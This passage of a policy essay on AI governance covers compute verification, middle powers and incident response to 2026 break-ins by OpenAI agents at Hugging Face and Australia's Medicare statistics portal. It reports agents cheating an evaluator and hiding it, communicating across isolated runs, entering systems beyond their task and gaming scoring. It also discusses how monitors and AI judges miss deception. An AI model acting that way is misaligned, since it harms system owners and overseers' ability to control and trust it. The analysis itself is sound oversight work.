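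Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to do 10²⁶ operations. One with 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months and would use roughly 14 megawatts, as much electricity as 11,000 American homes. The smaller site would be too slow to matter much, and satellites, power companies and whistleblowers would have a fair chance of finding the larger one.

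That is encouraging, but it won't last, because the limit, like California's threshold, would have to fall as training methods improve, and smaller sites would begin to matter. A limit on automated AI research would be even harder to verify, because it concerns what agents do inside a company, not how many chips they use. Barnett and Scher list roughly 400 research questions, many of them about such problems, including which computers would need monitoring after a halt.

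People who want international AI inspections often cite the 1987 arms control treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. But unlike AI, a missile has only one use, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, supports the case for narrow agreements because it required little trust. The partial nuclear test ban of the same year is an even better model. The two sides couldn't agree on inspections, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance, and still allowed underground tests.

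The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. This gives sceptics a strong argument against an AI treaty without verification, but little reason to oppose developing verification.

Governments should therefore start developing methods for verifying compliance before they agree on any limit on AI development. If they wait until an emergency convinces them they need a limit, they will have to choose between a treaty nobody can check and no treaty. Preparing now is a small burden by comparison, and it does not commit anyone to a halt.

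### What middle powers can do without the US or China

Countries that train few or no frontier models can't stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, but some of them make things that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. US pressure helped stop it from selling them to China, but on a visit to Beijing in November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insisted that export controls were his country's decision. He also opposed an American bill that would tighten them, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad. In a joint statement, he and his Chinese counterpart supported international governance of military AI and a role for the UN in it (World Journal, *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*). The statement isn't binding, but the Netherlands can talk to both the US and China, and it has something each of them wants.

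Middle powers can also use access to their markets to influence AI companies. If the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia all required the same incident report, a company would fill in one form, and it would lose customers in all five places if it refused. A company might withhold a model from these markets instead, but that would be less likely if the requirements were easy to meet, so requiring incident reports is a better first step than requiring licences.

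Governments can test open-weight models without permission and warn each other about what they find. Closed models are harder to test, because even AISI gets access only by agreement. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers could also check who is renting the chips. Singapore and Malaysia now have a practical reason to do this, since good checks might persuade Washington to relax its licensing rules.

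Finally, middle powers can work on verification while the leading AI powers argue. From 2007, Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, although Norway has no nuclear weapons. They used a mock warhead and looked for ways to let inspectors confirm what was inside without learning how to build one. Two middle powers could try the same with a data centre. One would run a secret training job, and the other would try to work out its size without seeing the code.

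## Responding to a serious incident

After an AI agent breaks into a computer system, someone has to notice, stop the agent, tell the system's owner, warn others who may be at risk and find out what went wrong. OpenAI's agents carried out two well-documented break-ins in summer 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems within days. Another agent entered the Australian government's health statistics website, and the government heard nothing about it for almost three months. Neither break-in seems to have done serious damage, but both show how people might respond to one that does.

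### Who knew what, and when

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a United Nations scientific panel's findings on how OpenAI's agents behaved between May and July 2026. In internal training and security tests, agents communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

The Australian dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

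| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | Agents send unauthorised traffic out of OpenAI's tests | Some OpenAI engineers, who don't grasp its wider significance |
| **18 June** (19 June in Australia) | An agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| **11–13 July** | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
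| **20 July** | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, and the public a day later |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| **26 August** | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on Hugging Face | The public, about Hugging Face only |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | Nobody in government until the next afternoon |
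| **15 September** | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency |
| **19 September** | A minister's staff pass on the news | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| **24 September** | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

Hugging Face's vigilance explains much of the difference. It disclosed the attack three days after it ended, which gave OpenAI a reason to check its own agents. METR's August report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored.

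Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach. The portal was an old, separate website where researchers looked up statistics. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach only because it reviewed billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

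A test that records only the agent's answer would miss a break-in like this. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes this point in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) and wants testers to examine agents' methods as well as whether they complete the task.

The Medicare breach also came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it in June and stopped similar tests, it might have prevented the larger attack. OpenAI did try to contain its agents at one point by rebuilding the service they were using and wiping their message board. But it restarted the tests without fixing whatever had led the agents to make the board, and within days they had built a new one.

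### Where the time went

OpenAI notified Australia of the breach 83 days after it happened. The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second is in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

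OpenAI attributed its part of the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable because false alarms waste defenders' time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and kept investigating. Services Australia needed only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after the email arrived.

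OpenAI had a good opportunity to warn the Australian government in person. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the formal notice. Nobody has shown that Altman knew about the breach at the time. If he didn't, OpenAI's security team hadn't told the person best placed to pass on the warning.

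OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, a mailbox meant for tips from the public. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which was true but made a break-in by OpenAI's own agent look like an outsider's helpful discovery. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that notices should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

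The Australian government then made its own mistakes. The email arrived at 2.42am, and Services Australia's security team found it almost 36 hours later, during a "daily sweep" of the mailbox. The portal stayed online until 6pm on 15 September, more than 135 hours after the email arrived. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, so a criminal who had found the same flaw would have had plenty of time to use it.

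Staff rated the breach "low" in impact, which was accurate if impact means harm. But the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so other departments needed to hear about it quickly. Services Australia hadn't told the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when an aide to the minister asked about it. The aide suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

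Officials also worried about publicity. Services Australia's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy helped the government control the announcement more than it protected the website. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is still open, because publication could help attackers.

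The announcement was too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles describing the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". The later timeline shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempt did no damage, but investigators also need to know about failed attempts, because a later one might succeed.

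### What reporting deadlines would have changed

California, New York and the EU all set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to an authority. The deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, so none would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. The table counts from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly discovered it.

| | Deadline | Latest date for a report | Time saved | Would it have applied? |
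|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 27 August | 14 days | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | No, because it starts in January 2027 and has a similar definition of an incident |
| **EU code of practice** | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days | Probably not, because the model was an internal experiment |

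The EU's code sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, for example, but ten to report a death. OpenAI has signed the code, but the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably covered this experiment, and the victim was in Australia.

Even if one of these rules had applied, OpenAI would have reported to an office in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and none of these offices had a duty to warn the Australian government. To help victims, a law must also require the company to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered and the cyber agency in that organisation's country.

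The deadlines would have changed even less in the Hugging Face attack, because companies tend to report quickly when the victim has already gone public. The UN panel's findings about deception suggest that the attack might meet California's definition of an incident. If so, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. But the law firm Sibenco (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July, within all three deadlines.

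A law would have to require companies to look for incidents in order to shorten the time before discovery. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' outside traffic every week and reported anything suspicious within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 29 June, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face. A weekly review would cost money and produce false alarms, especially at a company with billions of runs. Regulators could make the alarms manageable by asking for a few lines within 72 hours, and for a full report later only if the agent had entered a system without permission.

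OpenAI has also set itself deadlines. In mid-September, after disclosing six more incidents abroad, it promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August. The promise is weaker than a legal deadline because OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

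### Australia's Rapid Review

On the day of the announcement, the Australian government ordered a quick review of its own arrangements. The prime minister's department, PM&C, had to examine five subjects set out in PM&C's *Terms of Reference*: reporting requirements, coordination within government, the duties of AI companies, the adequacy of the law, and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include the following:

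- The government should consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It should also explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.
- Officials should examine criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a possible offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model.
- Agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen their basic cyber defences and expose fewer systems to the internet.
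- The AI Safety Institute should work out what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, and the government should encourage frontier AI companies to do research and safety work in Australia.
- Agencies responsible for national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, and propose changes.

Several of these commit the government only to considering action. The review itself creates no duty for companies to report rogue models immediately, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that they would have to. Australia's proposed law is still being drafted, and Piper Alderman lists the speed of notification among the questions ministers haven't settled.

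The protections for companies that report incidents are worth adopting if they favour companies that report quickly. Australia already limits how some information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents can be used against them, and the review suggests something similar for AI. Without protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. But a company that waits a month, as OpenAI did, shouldn't get the same protection as one that reports within days.

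Hacking laws usually require somebody to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Under the proposed "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. This would give companies a reason to monitor their agents, though courts would need to know what counts as reasonable. In the Medicare case, the federal police didn't even open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

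The review was quick, but it wasn't independent. PM&C worked with Services Australia and ASD, whose own handling of the incident was being reviewed. The public could see what had happened during the nine days only after Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents. Ministers released them 13 days after accepting the recommendations. An outside reviewer with the same emails might have been more critical of the government.

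### The PHP flaw

In October 2026 Britain dealt with a different kind of AI incident, after OpenAI's technology found security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the incident temporarily took 32 UK government services offline. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked with OpenAI to contain the effects.

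The cooperation went better than in Australia, because the company and the national cyber agency worked together while the danger was still current. In the Medicare case, ASD didn't contact OpenAI until almost three months after the break-in. But LBC doesn't say when OpenAI first told the NCSC about the flaws, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI reported faster. The operation also wasn't smooth, as 32 services were offline.

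The PHP flaws were also much easier for OpenAI to report, because it could present them as a useful discovery in someone else's software. In the Medicare notice, it had to admit that its own agent had broken in. Security researchers have spent decades developing ways to report software flaws. They tell the maintainers, give them time to fix the problem and then publish. No comparable routine exists for a company whose own agent has broken in somewhere, which may be why OpenAI used the vulnerability mailbox.

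The scale was different too. A flaw in PHP threatens organisations everywhere, so senior officials pay attention at once, but an attack on one old statistics portal rarely gets that attention, even when the method is new. Britain also had an experienced national cyber agency and an AI testing institute that already worked with OpenAI, while Australia's AI Safety Institute was less than a year old.

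Criminals can take advantage of a public warning by imitating it. In Professional Security (2026), James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance warns that they could send fake "urgent patch alerts" about the PHP flaws. Organisations therefore need a way to check that a warning is genuine, which is another reason for companies and cyber agencies to exchange contact details before an emergency.

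### Plans for when prevention fails

In March, before any of these incidents, Mengesha (2026) argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. The policies specify which tests a model must pass and when a company should withhold it, but give much less guidance on how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should act together when a safeguard fails.

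He accepts that prevention matters most, but points out that even 99% reliability wouldn't be enough. Suppose 100 situations in a year could each lead to a serious incident, and precautions have a 99% chance of working in each. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Preparation is a public good, so companies underinvest in it. They also have a commercial reason to be vague about their plans, because a company that publishes exactly when it would shut a model down loses some freedom to bargain with regulators later.

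Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a library of possible emergency scenarios kept by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Companies and agencies would file an "if-then" plan for each one, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as a company planning to call a government office that has no plan for answering. The scenarios would be public, but only the authority and the parties involved would see the detailed plans.

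He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. A company could also put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. That would give companies some reason to follow their plans, but someone would have to determine whether the trigger had been met, and the company would often hold the evidence.

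The design borrows from two older systems. Under the first, the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization if the event could become an international emergency. Officials report while they are still investigating, the opposite of what OpenAI did in August. Mengesha concedes that countries have formally promised more under these rules than they are able to do.

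He takes the idea of a shared vocabulary from nuclear safety. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and people in different countries understand what a level means without having to discuss it during an emergency. An event can be rated even if nobody was hurt, because failed safety barriers count too. By that logic, the Medicare breach might have rated low for harm but high for what it revealed about OpenAI's controls.

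AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody has been hurt, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this is an emergency. AI companies and governments also have less time to learn from small accidents than the nuclear industry did.

### Would a filed plan have helped?

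A plan could have shortened two of the three delays in the Medicare case. The table shows the most a registry could achieve, which would require everyone to follow their plan.

| Delay | What happened | With notification plans | With weekly traffic reviews too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI finds the breach** | 54 days | 54 days | 7 days |
| **OpenAI tells Australia** | 29 days | 3 days | 3 days |
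| **News reaches the prime minister's office** | 9 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total** | 92 days | 58 days | 11 days |

Most of the possible gain comes from searching for problems nobody has recognised yet, which a plan for responding to known problems can easily leave out. The choice of trigger therefore matters a great deal. If OpenAI's plan had applied only when an agent caused harm outside the company, the traffic in May wouldn't have triggered it. A plan that applied whenever traffic left a test and nobody could explain it within a day would have triggered a search, even if the engineers didn't understand what the traffic meant.

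A scenario library could also be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare properly, as Mengesha recognises. Hardly anyone would have thought to include an agent that researches skin medicines and ends up inside a statistics portal. A better scenario would be an agent entering any system it has no permission to use, whatever its task.

A registry in one country may not protect another. If OpenAI had filed a plan in California, it might have named only American contacts. Mengesha proposes that countries start with their own registries and make the procedures compatible, because a global agreement would take too long. To help Australia, the American plan would have needed to cover foreign victims from the start.

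The most serious objection is that companies and agencies may file plans they can't or won't carry out. In 2024, two years before the breach, Australia's audit office found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. It also found that, despite its written procedures, the agency wasn't well placed to keep operating or recover after a major incident.

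A small registry would still be worth setting up. It could start with a few pages from each company that name the person to call, the events that trigger a call and the time limit for making it. This would have saved Australia up to a month at almost no cost. Bonds and scores for the quality of plans need not be added until drills show which promises people keep.

### What a prepared government has in place

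Most of what a government needs is inexpensive, and much of it has little to do with AI. A prepared government has at least the following:

- A contact point for AI companies that someone watches day and night. Services Australia had a security operations centre that never closed, but its mailbox for warnings got only a daily check.
- A rule that any break-in by an AI agent goes to the national cyber agency and the government's AI experts on the same day, however little damage it did.
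- A unit that can investigate rogue agents, such as Britain's new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit. Its investigators will need the agent's activity logs and details of the tools it could use, so the law should make companies keep such records for a minimum period. Until then, the unit may have to rely on companies' goodwill, as AISI does.
- A list of old systems, and someone with the authority to disconnect them. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (2026), which sets security rules for government bodies, had warned that frontier AI makes old systems more dangerous. After the breach, ministers ordered departments to review theirs urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).
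- Contacts abroad. Britain and Australia agreed to cooperate on AI security risks on 25 May, as DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) announced, less than a month before the breach. Such an agreement could let one government pass on a company's warning within hours, provided the company warns at least one of them.
- An agreed time for telling the public, such as a week after the owner closes the flaw, unless an independent official approves a longer delay and records the reason.

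Finally, governments need to practise their response. On 22 June the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US told organisations to test their response plans, train their teams and assume that breaches will happen (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). This was four days after the Medicare breach, which nobody had yet noticed. One useful drill would be to send an agency a realistic notice at 2.42am on a Thursday, without warning the staff, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect the system.

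## Which institutions can cover for another's failure

Whether one institution can cover for another depends mostly on the task. In July 2026 Hugging Face partly covered for a failure at OpenAI by disclosing the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In September OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unread for 36 hours, and nobody covered for the delay because OpenAI had apparently told nobody else in the government.

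### Best effort, weakest effort and total effort

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, for which only the smallest does. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), applied the three types to goods that countries supply. For example, one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but a disease can spread again from any country that hasn't eliminated it.

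Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 7 and 2. They get 9 units of a best-shot good, 2 of a weakest-link good and 18 of a good that depends on their combined effort. If the third country raises its effort from 2 to 5, the weakest-link good rises to 5 and the best-shot good stays at 9. If the first country instead goes from 9 to 12, the best-shot good rises to 12 and the weakest-link good stays at 2.

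| Task | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing what a model can do** | Best effort | One good test informs every country that sees the result |
| **Inventing safety methods and drafting standards** | Best effort | Others can copy a good method or text |
| **Paying for research and training people** | Total effort | Three grants of £10 million buy about as much as one of £30 million |
| **Collecting incident reports** | Total effort | Each report gives others something to look for |
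| **Auditing companies' controls** | Weakest effort | One company's good controls don't restrain another's agents |
| **Preventing the release of dangerous open weights** | Weakest effort | A release anywhere reaches everyone |

These types are approximate. AISI's Zero Energy results are as useful in Chile as in Britain, but only because AISI published them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes public goods from club goods, whose owner can exclude people from using them. A secret test result is a club good. AISI can cover for a country without a testing institute because it publishes results, but CAISSI can't do this for outsiders while it publishes nothing.

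Laws are partly an exception to the weakest-effort rule, because a strict law can cover for a lax one if a company wants to sell where the strict law applies. A company that sells a closed model worldwide may find it easiest to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, and a company-wide audit in Illinois would also be informative in California. A strict law does little about open weights released elsewhere, or about a company that uses its model only internally.

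The weakest company matters as well as the weakest country. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. Even if companies mean well, the more of them decide separately, the more likely it is that one makes a harmful mistake, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

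Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide best-shot goods the most, since each can hope that someone else will make the effort. They do better with weakest-link goods because anyone who contributes too little also reduces their own supply. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

The first result fits government testing reasonably well, since few countries pay for much of it. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may gain enough from such a good to pay for it alone, and Britain seems to have decided that it does. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country with lax rules may attract AI companies and gain more than it loses. Barrett treats agreements on what states should refrain from doing as a separate problem, and limits on AI development fall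 into that category.

### Four steps that all have to work

Several institutions have to act in turn to stop a dangerous system. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of detecting a problem and an 80% chance of reporting it to the right office. Officials then have a 70% chance of making the right decision, and a regulator has an 80% chance of enforcing it. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked. The chance that the whole chain works is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%, which is well below the 70% chance at the weakest step.

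Perfect detection would raise the whole chain's success rate only to 45%. Raising the rate of good decisions from 70% to 80% would raise it slightly more, to 46%. For the chain to work 80% of the time, each of the four steps would need to succeed nearly 95% of the time.

A second route can help more. Suppose a whistleblower can take the same problem to a different decision maker, with the same chances of success at each step. If the two routes are completely independent, at least one works about 64% of the time. If both end at the same regulator, the figure is 60%. Adding more routes to that regulator would bring the figure closer to 80% but never above it, because the regulator enforces only 80% of decisions.

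Additional evaluators can make up for one that misses a danger, but not for a government that lacks the authority to act on it. The US has no general federal power to stop a model. If neither export controls nor state laws cover a danger, an attempt to stop the model might succeed 10% of the time. The chance of both finding the danger and stopping the model then couldn't exceed 10%, even if METR, Apollo and AISI all found the problem on the first day.

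### Checkers who miss the same problems

Several institutions can also check the same thing at the same step. If four checkers each catch 60% of problems independently, the chance that all four miss a given problem is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, compared with 40% for one checker alone. This reduction is the best argument for having many evaluators.

Now suppose a company hides 20% of its problems from every checker, perhaps by not handing over one set of transcripts. To still catch 60% of all problems, each checker must catch 75% of the visible ones. Together the checkers miss only 0.4% of the visible problems, but they miss all the hidden ones. They therefore miss about 20% of all problems, eight times as many as before, even though each checker's catch rate is the same.

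A fifth checker with the same access as the other four would reduce the share of problems missed by about a quarter of a percentage point. A fifth checker that saw only the problems hidden from the other four, and caught half of them, would reduce that share from 20% to 10%. This checker would look very weak if judged alone, because it would catch only 10% of all problems.

Checkers who use the same methods are likely to miss the same problems, as are checkers who rely on the same access. If four checkers all look for deception by reading a model's written reasoning, they will all miss a model that deceives without writing anything down. A shared funder can also steer them towards the same questions. It is therefore better to have one team read transcripts, another try to defeat the monitoring, a third interview employees and a fourth receive tips from whistleblowers, with different funders.

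Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI systems used to judge other AI systems. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to classify the relationship between two pieces of text, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected by chance.

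Such a panel provides roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the answers, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging can cancel judges' separate mistakes but can't reveal the ones they all make.

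The study didn't test safety audits, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. But companies already use models to search transcripts that no human could finish reading. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. Humans should therefore check a sample of the transcripts that the models agree are harmless.

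### Everyone waits for someone else

Some institutions fail because they are waiting for each other. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI largely because the standards were late. Auditors want a law and a standard before they decide what to check. Standards committees need research on questions such as how often a safe agent may exceed its instructions. Researchers need access to models, and companies may refuse to give it until a law requires them to.

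Each institution has a sensible reason to wait for the others. Suppose the research takes one year, the standard three, the law one and a half, and training the auditors one. Done in sequence, this work would take six and a half years. If everyone started now and spent an extra year correcting whatever didn't fit, they would finish in four.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asked Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies build their own evaluation teams and hire outside ones. A legislature could easily delay funding a public tester over this question, although the question has a good answer. Public testers can use secret knowledge of weapons, examine open-weight models whose developers hire no evaluators, and repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests. America's road safety agency similarly runs its own crash tests and publishes the results,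 even though manufacturers run crash tests too.

Companies can also start preparing before the standards arrive, as a member of JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI standards, argues in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*. The author is right that the AI Act doesn't require certification, and expects the finished standards to confirm that companies preparing now are on the right track. The author advises such companies, so has an interest in encouraging them to prepare.

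Starting early also produces evidence that other institutions are waiting for. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that incident reports and structured safety arguments would show when current methods begin to fail. A standards committee could learn more from a year of imperfect incident reports than from another year of discussing how the reports should be written.

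### Who can go first

The best first moves are cheap for the party that makes them and useful even if nobody follows.

| First move | Cost to whoever goes first | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **A victim discloses an attack** (Hugging Face, July 2026) | Some embarrassment | OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and found more incidents |
| **A company admits evaluators** (Anthropic, October 2026) | Staff time and exposure to criticism | OpenAI promised the same and began more limited pilots |
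| **A government tests without a law** (Britain, from 2023) | About £66m a year by 2026 | Warnings that the national cyber agency uses, but no power to stop a release |
| **A state requires transparency** (California, 2025) | Little, since the main companies already published frameworks | New York copied most of the definitions, and a federal bill improved on them |
| **Donors pay an evaluator** (METR) | About $71m committed in six months | METR can refuse company fees, but still needs companies' permission |

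Hugging Face's disclosure probably achieved the most for its cost. The other moves also spread, but the followers often did less than the leader.

Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty historical mechanisms they studied began as one rule set by one party. Before the US had a central bank, for example, New York's clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread, published its findings and suspended or expelled those that failed. Laws took over later. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember first moves that succeeded than those that failed.

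One proposal is for a company to start by publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. This would reveal nothing about how the models work. A promise to slow down would put the company at a much greater disadvantage because it is racing other companies. Under the proposal, companies would make that promise in a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

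A weak first law can do harm if it binds the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for uses such as hospitals. A weak safety rule that covers only the specialists can backfire, perhaps because the creator does less safety work once the specialists have to do it. In the model, stronger rules that bind both can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other's effort. The result is theoretical, but it gives lawmakers a good reason not to start by regulating whichever group lobbies least.

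### A game with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people cooperate better when they know the threshold for disaster. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everyone in it suffered a large loss.

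| What the group knew | Chips needed | Loss per person | Average bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and loss** | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Threshold only** | 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Loss only** | 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Neither** | 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In the uncertain versions, a spinning wheel set the threshold or the loss after the students had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none of them avoided it.

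Contributions collapse when the threshold is uncertain because no student gains by buying an expensive chip alone. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, and the other nine students buy 15 each, the last student can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from each of these chips, so all ten students would do best if everyone bought every chip.

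Pledges didn't solve this. Before buying, the students told each other how many chips they intended to buy. Where only the threshold was uncertain, the average group pledged 158 chips and bought 77. In the versions with a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Only two groups failed there, each because one member broke a pledge. This is the weakest-link problem again. Aiming for a few spare chips would have made a group safer.

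Mengesha uses experiments of this kind to argue that AI companies underinvest in preparing for disasters. He writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that it collapses only when the location is uncertain. Governments may therefore be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad an AI disaster would be, provided they agree on what would set it off.

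Nobody knows at what capability people would lose control of AI agents, or even whether there is a single threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they didn't know the probabilities either, which is closer to the situation with AI. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large, with behaviour changing sharply around the dividing line. Better testing might therefore not help until it brings uncertainty below that line. Later experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

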